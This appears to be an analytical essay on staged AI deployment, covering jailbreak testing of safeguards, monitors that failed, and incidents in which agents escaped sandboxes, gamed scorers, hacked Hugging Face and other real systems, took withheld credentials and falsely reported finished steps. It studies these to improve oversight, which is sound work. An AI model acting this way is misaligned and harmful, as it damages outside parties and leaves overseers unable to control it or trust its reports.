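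Outside testers have examined the classifier too. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked it, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models with automatic approval, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. But Trajectory Labs had designed the attacks to beat an older model, Opus 4.7, and used its own browser connection instead of Claude in Chrome. Attacks adapted to the current models and the real extension would be a harder test.

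A classifier's mistakes may also be more alike than people's. If 1,000 users see the same dangerous request, the experiment suggests that about 136 will refuse it, and some of them may report it. If the classifier misses the request for one user, it may well miss it for all 1,000, and then no user will see it and be able to report it.

Willison's view had shifted by then, and a post about Anthropic's study (Willison, 2026) agreed that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval. But Willison pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it let through and asked for more independent confirmation. One attack Willison had in mind uses a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running a test. The command looks routine, but the tool that fetches the files steals the user's data. Willison doubted that any version of the classifier could stop this,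 and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Such limits work even when neither the user nor the classifier recognises the attack, but every expansion of an agent's permissions removes some of them.

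## How are models with dangerous capabilities released in stages?

A browser agent does harm when it makes a mistake or an attacker tricks it, but other models are dangerous when they do exactly what the user asks. If a model can find security flaws in software and write programs that exploit them, a criminal can use it to break into a hospital's computers. The developer therefore has to choose the first users based on what they are likely to do with the model. A random 1% of users, as in Apple's phased updates, would probably include some criminals, and even one might do serious harm.

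Choosing trustworthy users keeps the harm low, but, as in the browser pilots, their good behaviour doesn't show what attackers would do. Evidence for a wider release has to come mainly from experts who try to break the model's safeguards.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI introduced staged release to language models with GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February 2019, the company published only the smallest version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

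The nine months gave researchers time to study how convincing the text was and to build tools for detecting it. But the lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented any, since the model may never have been very dangerous. Two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, so OpenAI could not have kept the ability from the public for much longer. Anyone could download each version OpenAI released, so the stages limited how powerful the available model was but not who could use it.

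### Fifty organisations with the full model

Anthropic did the reverse in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, giving the full model to a small audience. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

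About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, did not require it to withhold the model from everyone else. The limit was voluntary, and Anthropic could have lifted it at any time.

Anthropic picked organisations that maintain software many others depend on. When a browser's developer fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, even if they never use Mythos. A small group can therefore provide much of the benefit, which is rarely true of an ordinary pilot.

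According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 2 June, the company expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards first. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

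### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. The two have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Three days after the release, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both versions until July.

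A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for such a release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. The safeguards were therefore the newest and most important part of Fable 5.

Fable's cyber safeguards use a probe to monitor the model's internal activity during every conversation. The probe passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which helps determine whether to block it. When something is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect to Fable through their own software get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

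Opus 4.8 is a safer model to fall back on because it is much worse at cyberattacks. In one of Anthropic's tests, the models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

A fallback also makes false alarms less disruptive, since a harmless request still gets an answer, though a worse one. Anthropic could therefore make the classifiers strict. It told Axios that it was being deliberately conservative and expected to divert fewer harmless requests over time (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Early on, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable fall back in roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index of economically useful work, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic later revised the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms substantially. Starting strict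 and loosening later is a sensible way to stage a safeguard, because the early mistakes mostly cause inconvenience.

Before the release, Anthropic and outside testers tried to jailbreak the cyber safeguards. The most serious result would have been a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks most or all cyber tasks.

| Tester | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
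| Public bug bounty, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable's | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable's | One method that produced a Firefox exploit, after five days of adapting it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, and for some multi-step attacks after about two more days |

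The last row deserves the most weight because it covers government experts attacking the finished product. They had not completed a long attack reliably when Anthropic released the model, but they were still working on one. The public bounty was much larger, but its participants could not fully automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked, as a real attacker might.

Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, it plans to update them quickly. That plan works only for jailbreaks Anthropic learns about, and a criminal who finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

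The safeguards may also act late. In a test of exploit writing, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Fable could have done useful work for an attacker by then, even if it never finished the exploit.

Anthropic kept the same design for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. In June, flagged requests had gone to the latest Opus model. Anthropic was offering Opus 5.5 by November, but *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8 in most of Anthropic's apps, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5.

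The likely reason is that the latest Opus is no longer weak enough. Anthropic was by then offering Opus 5.5 to the general public with safeguards. Without them, it scored 67.6% on one cybersecurity test in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had recently restricted to vetted users, scored 61.7%, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. A developer that restricts models by name has to keep revising the list, and it relies more on safeguards each time a publicly available model catches up with a restricted one.

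### Deciding whom to trust

Trusted access means giving a hazardous capability only to vetted people or organisations. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme began in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited scheme for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It was also much broader, opening OpenAI's security model to thousands of developers when only a few companies had Mythos, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*.

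OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. If a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a scan for affected versions. A vetted user gets the exploit and can use it to check whether a repair worked. If that user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website, it offers only a defensive check. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, will run the exploit.

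OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and does not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. The stages therefore differ mostly in which requests the model will carry out. Anthropic began by restricting a more capable model, then moved towards OpenAI's approach with Fable and Mythos. OpenAI moved towards Anthropic's original approach when it initially restricted GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

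By October, Anthropic had tiers of its own, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks and exploit writing | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
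| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The number of users shrinks as the permissions grow, so the two don't increase exposure at the same time. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the cap, all its workspaces automatically lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier.

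In April, only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. Six months later, an independent researcher with a paid account and a government photo ID could apply for access to one through the lowest tier, which has more safeguards than the higher tiers.

An identity check can't show what a user intends, but it still deters some misuse, because investigators would have a name and a banned user would find it harder to return. It doesn't help if a criminal takes over an honest user's account, so both companies require stronger login security for their more permissive access. The companies also want to see how people use the models. Anthropic normally requires program members to let it retain their data, and OpenAI may limit its permissive models on outside platforms where it can't tell who the user is.

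In August, Anthropic added a way to widen access without checking every user so closely. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that customers can have Mythos scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, each of which a person must approve. Customers cannot give the model instructions directly, which removes most opportunities for jailbreaks. The approach still depends on customers scanning only their own code, because a list of unfixed flaws could also help an attacker.

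### Unauthorised access from the first day

A small group in a private online chat began using Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. They got in through a contractor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. They were still using it when Bloomberg reported the breach about two weeks later.

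The known harm was slight. The group used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. A source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, but Anthropic said it had found no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. Still, Anthropic was lucky that the group showed restraint, since nobody had vetted them.

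David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies. If each person has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 people and 95% with 3,000. A developer who counts organisations instead of people can badly underestimate this risk.

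Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but that does not follow from the breach, and he offered no direct evidence for it. Hobbyists using a hosted model are a smaller problem than a government with a copy of the weights, because Anthropic can cut off the hobbyists' access once it finds them.

This leak came through one of Anthropic's suppliers, so choosing partners more carefully would not have prevented it. The count should also include the developer's staff and contractors. Leaks become likely even in a fairly small programme, so the developer needs to detect unfamiliar users quickly, which Anthropic apparently failed to do.

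### When the weights are public

Anthropic and OpenAI run these models on computers they control or through cloud companies they work with, so they can tighten a classifier, ban a user or withdraw a model. A developer who publishes the weights gives up all of these options. Anyone can copy the files, run them privately and pass them on, so a rollback removes the model only from the developer's website.

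The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in two steps, first as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and then as published weights on 4 November. During the 12 days between, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model if it had seen serious misuse. After that, it could only publish advice or a better version, which users would not have to install.

Safeguards that run alongside a model, such as Fable's classifiers, don't protect published weights, because people who run the model themselves can leave the safeguards out. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit the model's dangerous knowledge.

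This safeguard has to hold permanently because Moonshot cannot strengthen it in copies that people already have. A model with strong general programming skills may infer much of what Moonshot left out, and someone with attack data could try to train it on the rest. Publishing weights therefore needs to meet a much stricter standard than launching a hosted service. Twelve days is also a short time to find out what determined attackers can do.

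Anthropic acknowledged that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing its weights. It did not think such states were prioritising this. A state that stole the weights could use the model without being on Anthropic's list of trusted users, just as if the weights had been published.

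Open weights also have advantages for defenders. A small hospital's security team can use Kimi K3.1 Pro without applying to anyone, keep its data private and be sure that no company or government will cut off its access.

### A head start for whom?

Anthropic argues that Glasswing gave defenders time to repair software before similar models became generally available or reached criminals. Mythos Preview did have a lead over fully public models. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 around its June release and found that it performed about as well as Mythos Preview on expert-level cyber tasks and better than GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model the institute had tested. Defenders also used some of that time well. In April, the browser maker Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox.

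But a flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, because models can find so many. The first partners found over 10,000 in about eight weeks. If they continued at that pace for six months and repaired only half, about 16,000 known flaws would still be open, and the partners' lists of them would be worth stealing.

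Security fixes can also help attackers, who can study what changed and target people who have not updated. According to Axios, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows flaw. The head start helps a household whose browser updates automatically, but a hospital that takes three months to test each update may be in more danger than before.

Critics also complain that AI companies now decide who can defend themselves best. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also points out that selective access lets the companies make money from their most powerful models while keeping control of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", though OpenAI competes with Anthropic and was selling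 its own restricted models.

The complaint is stronger for some partners than for others. Giving the Linux Foundation early access protects anyone who uses Linux, but giving it to a company that sells security products mainly protects that company's customers. It also gives the company an advantage over rivals whose customers may need protection just as much. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced tools, while Glasswing had about 200 members in June. Small firms are the least likely to get early access and, in Lindner's view, may struggle most against AI-assisted attacks.

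An open release in April would have removed the unfairness, but it would have given criminals the model on the same day as everyone else. A better remedy is to publish the rules for admission, as Anthropic eventually did, and to have someone with no product to sell apply them. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be the best home for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. As of October, Anthropic was still deciding who got access, with help from the US government for the top tier, so a power company in a country on bad terms with the US may not trust the process.

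The value of waiting also depends on how soon competitors catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared five months later, although their release alone doesn't show that the model matches Mythos Preview. A delay of a few months helps a lot with browsers, whose makers can send out fixes overnight, but much less with equipment that engineers update once a year.

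A head start helps defenders even less in biology, where they cannot send everyone a software update. In one of Anthropic's exercises, biologists used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams without specialists in plant disease outperformed all three teams that had them. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model can replace some scarce expertise. If it could do the same for someone designing a weapon, a few months would not be enough to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. Restricted access would therefore have to last much longer than it has in cybersecurity.

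## Is use inside the company a safe first stage?

Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to its own staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the restricted outside release. Using a model inside the company that built it, before or without outside release, is called internal deployment. Exposure depends on how many people use the model, who they are, what the model is allowed to do and how often it acts. Inside the company, the model can be allowed to do more and can act more often than anywhere else, so internal deployment may be less cautious than its small audience of employees makes it look.

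### A small audience with wide permissions

Customers usually get a model that refuses harmful requests and has filters around it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that staff may get a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. They may also connect it to private code, company servers and other AI systems, and let it start training runs.

Employees share many of these systems, so one person's agent can damage everyone's work. When a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

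The harm can also reach later products, because AI companies use their newest models to write code, generate training data and test other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised model could put exploitable flaws into code, manipulate safety research or poison its successors' training data. A customer who waits for the last stage of the next model's rollout could still get a flaw introduced this way.

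### Why companies start with their own staff

The case for starting with internal use is that employees are skilled and identifiable, and the company controls the computers. It can record what the model does and switch it off without interrupting a customer's service.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use in 2026, staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had not caught. The model had escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and began monitoring whole sessions before restoring limited access.

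OpenAI argues that it could do all this because the use was limited and monitored. That is a good argument for a small first stage if the monitoring continues. But Anthropic found that as Mythos Preview proved reliable, its staff used it more broadly, often with wider permissions and less human involvement. Having skilled people watch may not help much either, since the professional testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

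### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let staff try a new model as soon as its test results during training looked good enough. Mythos Preview was so much more capable than earlier models that the company added a 24-hour review by a small group. Nobody could run the model in internal agent tools such as Claude Code until the review ended. Anthropic wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems.

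Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They tested whether the model could evade safeguards and whether it hid dangerous abilities by underperforming. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents, and security staff tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation.

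The model refused to help with the thefts, even under pressure, and the team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The team also found that the model sometimes falsely reported completing steps, and that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. The team recommended going ahead.

Staff later saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In some, the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In another, it published internal technical material against the user's wishes. Anthropic concedes that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to staff.

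Part of the explanation is that the model covered up misconduct so rarely that the team would have needed at least three million coding sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. Anthropic also found that its automated tester struggled to imitate very long sessions, where the worst behaviour occurred, and that the 24-hour limit encouraged staff to look for the most blatant failures. Such a short review can't show that a model is safe to leave working overnight, though it can stop one that readily agrees to steal its own weights.

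Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) conclude in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that testing before use cannot be the main safeguard. They note that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. They would rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

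That advice applies inside a company too. Anthropic seems to have gone from a small testing group to widespread staff use in one step. It could have added a stage that limited the model to copies of internal systems, or to tasks that needed no access to shared ones. The company clearly learned a great deal from internal use, because it adjusted the model's training several times in response to what staff saw. But a small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents, which suggests that internal use was more dangerous as well as more informative.

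### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their actions seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

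Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

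The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also attacked one other outside service and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

No public rollout schedule could have prevented this attack. The model behind most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would never have entered such a schedule. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but without the safeguards OpenAI gives customers. A schedule limits harm by limiting who uses a product, and Hugging Face was not using either model in this test.

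OpenAI did have several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled July's outage did not know the message board existed |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
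| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared service, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

By 19 July, the main attack had been over for six days. OpenAI could have shut the test down quickly at any point, but the people with the authority to do so did not understand what the agents were doing. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the expiring licence in Manski's drug proposal, the rule makes stopping the default when nobody is sure.

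OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack.

The product safeguards might have made an even larger difference. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. At that ratio, 1,000 agents without these safeguards carry as much risk of such attacks as 100,000 with them.

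METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read many of the agents' messages and private reasoning. The scope of their review excluded the earlier incidents during training and how OpenAI handled its own investigation, so the account of the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's four incidents

The attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The company found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were supposed to attack invented targets and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

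In the most damaging case, Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model attacked a third company but stopped once it identified the target as real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, a January attack that its first search had missed and that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

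Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. On closer study, it decided that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release audits.

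The follow-up also exposed a weakness in close observation. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The classifiers that protect Fable 5's customers would have blocked all three of the incidents Anthropic studied in depth. A company that has to switch off such classifiers for a test needs another barrier that doesn't depend on the model's judgment, such as a network with no internet access.

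### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

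Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each case as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state's other demands matter more. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

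OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Anthropic's incidents partly support this, but a widely known problem is also easier to foresee. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state is relying on general laws. Its law on advanced AI, SB 53, would have been little help, because it requires developers to report critical safety incidents only if they injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

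### Rules that begin at the market

Most product regulation assumes that a company develops a product before selling it, and that the danger begins with the sale. Kwon and Casper found traces of this assumption in all four sets of AI rules they examined in January 2026.

| Rules | Do they reach internal use? | What can regulators learn about it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use | Mainly the company's general safety framework, since detailed reports are due when a model goes on the market |
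| California's SB 53 | Yes, but key terms such as "extensively" have no definition | Quarterly risk summaries, without the underlying test data |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined terms | Similar summaries, and a register of developers but not of their internal models |
| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Yes on paper, but regulators cannot enforce it before outside release | Code, data and weights on request, if they already know which company to ask |

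Staff can also retrain an internal model or connect it to new systems on any day, with no release date to prompt a new assessment. Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use before its outside release could have fallen entirely between two quarterly reports.

In Europe, the main uncertainty is what counts as research. Kwon and Casper consider the exemption in Article 2(6) of the AI Act narrow, because it covers only systems that a company develops and deploys solely for scientific research. A model that also writes the company's ordinary software would not qualify. OpenAI's research prototype might qualify, but it would be much harder to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.7 existed only for science.

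Companies have a better argument in Article 2(8), which excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market or into service, though not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic both intended their tests to stay isolated, so a court might have to decide whether such a test counts as real-world once the model has reached real systems. If the court goes by the company's intention, the law offers least protection when containment fails, but going by the outcome means a company cannot know which rules apply until something has gone wrong.

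### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For example, a company would state how long its models work without human direction and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. It would also say which uses it forbids and whether anyone has tried to fool its monitors.

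Such reports could reveal trade secrets, or help an attacker or a misaligned model evade the safeguards. News that a competitor had shifted much of its computing power to internal research might also make other companies hurry. The proposal therefore limits public reports to summaries and gives the details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. That seems workable, since OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

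Charnock and colleagues also define an internal model by the work it does, such as AI research or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use it too. Kwon and Casper's definition covers only models that no one outside the company can use. The broader definition is more useful here because GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7 were commercial models that caused damage when used without the usual safeguards.

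An honest summary of a company's monitoring can still mislead. Before July, OpenAI could truthfully have reported that it monitored its models' reasoning in a significant majority of internal coding-agent use, but the attack came from tests outside that coverage. Regulators should also ask which runs lack such monitoring and what the models in those runs can reach, and they should have outsiders check the answers. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems found several new weaknesses.

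## Why have bad updates got through staged rollouts?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test that no rollout schedule covered. Companies that stage their releases have also sent harmful updates to everyone, and several have published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Some of these updates bypassed the stages, or went through them without the faulty part running. In other cases, people had evidence of a problem before launch but went ahead despite it or never read it.

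### A file that reached every server at once

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. A "feature file" lists the traits the model should consider. Because attackers keep changing their methods, Cloudflare regenerates the file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network.

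On 18 November 2025, the file grew too large and caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) traces the problem to a change in database permissions. The change gave the query that builds the file access to a second set of tables, so the query listed many features more than once. The software that reads the file had room for 200 features, well above the roughly 60 that the model used. The new file exceeded that limit, the software crashed, and visitors to Cloudflare's customers' sites saw error pages.

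Cloudflare already had a careful process for releasing software. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan it published a month later, each new version went first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on the free plan. If monitoring found a problem, the system could restore the old version automatically. Configuration changes, including the feature file, skipped this process and reached data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds.

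The database change was gradual, but that made the fault harder to find and didn't confine it to part of the network. The file came out wrong only when the query ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions. If a quarter of the database had them, about one file in four would be bad, and each bad file would go to every server, so the whole network would break a quarter of the time.

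Engineers also had no control group, because every file, good or bad, went to the whole network. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time.

A quick rollback depends on knowing which component to roll back. An automated test caught the first errors within three minutes, but staff needed about two hours to become confident that the file was the cause. After stopping new files from going out, they restored most traffic within six minutes by sending out an old one.

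Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that used the scores to block bots turned away many real visitors. A gate that counted only server errors would have let the file through on that version.

### The off switch nobody had tried

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare had another outage. It was gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Staff then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer, so they turned the tool off through the global configuration system, which has no stages (Cloudflare, 2025). Turning it off triggered a bug that had been in the older software for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of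 Cloudflare's web traffic.

The switch was one of Cloudflare's emergency controls. Staff had used it successfully in earlier incidents, and they followed the written procedure, but nobody had applied it to this type of rule before. An off switch can easily be the least-tested part of a system, because people rarely use it. Developers of an agent should try switching off a tool while the agent is using it. Otherwise, they may first learn during an emergency that an agent interrupted while moving a folder deletes the originals without finishing the copies.

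Staff also had no need to hurry. The testing tool had no effect on customers, so they could have sent the change through the slower system. After the November outage, Cloudflare had promised to stage such changes, but it had not finished the work.

Cloudflare planned, by the end of March 2026, to require every team to define in advance how to recognise a failed configuration change, how quickly to expand a successful one and what to do if something went wrong. An automated routing error at a Miami data centre on 22 January, listed on Cloudflare's *Post Mortem* page, happened while this work was still under way.

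Cloudflare's 2026 *Code Orange* follow-up reports that the work is complete and that internal configuration changes now go out gradually "in most cases". If a server cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Cloudflare says a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

Some changes go to free customers first. This protects paying customers, but it cannot test features that only paying customers use. The free customers also did not volunteer, unlike the people who joined Anthropic's browser pilot.

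When no old file is available, Cloudflare decides case by case whether to let traffic through or block it. For bot detection, it chose to let traffic through, because a few unwanted visitors do less harm than an outage. If the classifier that approves an agent's actions failed, letting every action through would be dangerous, since every user's agent could then run unchecked. A developer would do better to keep the previous classifier running and, if that also fails, make the agent stop or ask the user.

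Cloudflare also wrote engineering rules, and AI reviewers now check all its code against them. If a reviewer flags a possible violation, a person has to examine the change too. Cloudflare says the rules would have stopped both faults before release. That is plausible, since it wrote some of them in response to those faults, but they may not cover the next one. The AI reviewers can also change, so updates to them need their own checks before release.

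### CrowdStrike's missing value

CrowdStrike had a similar gap in July 2024, with worse results because its software runs on customers' own computers. The software, Falcon, watches for signs of an attack. New versions went first to CrowdStrike's staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

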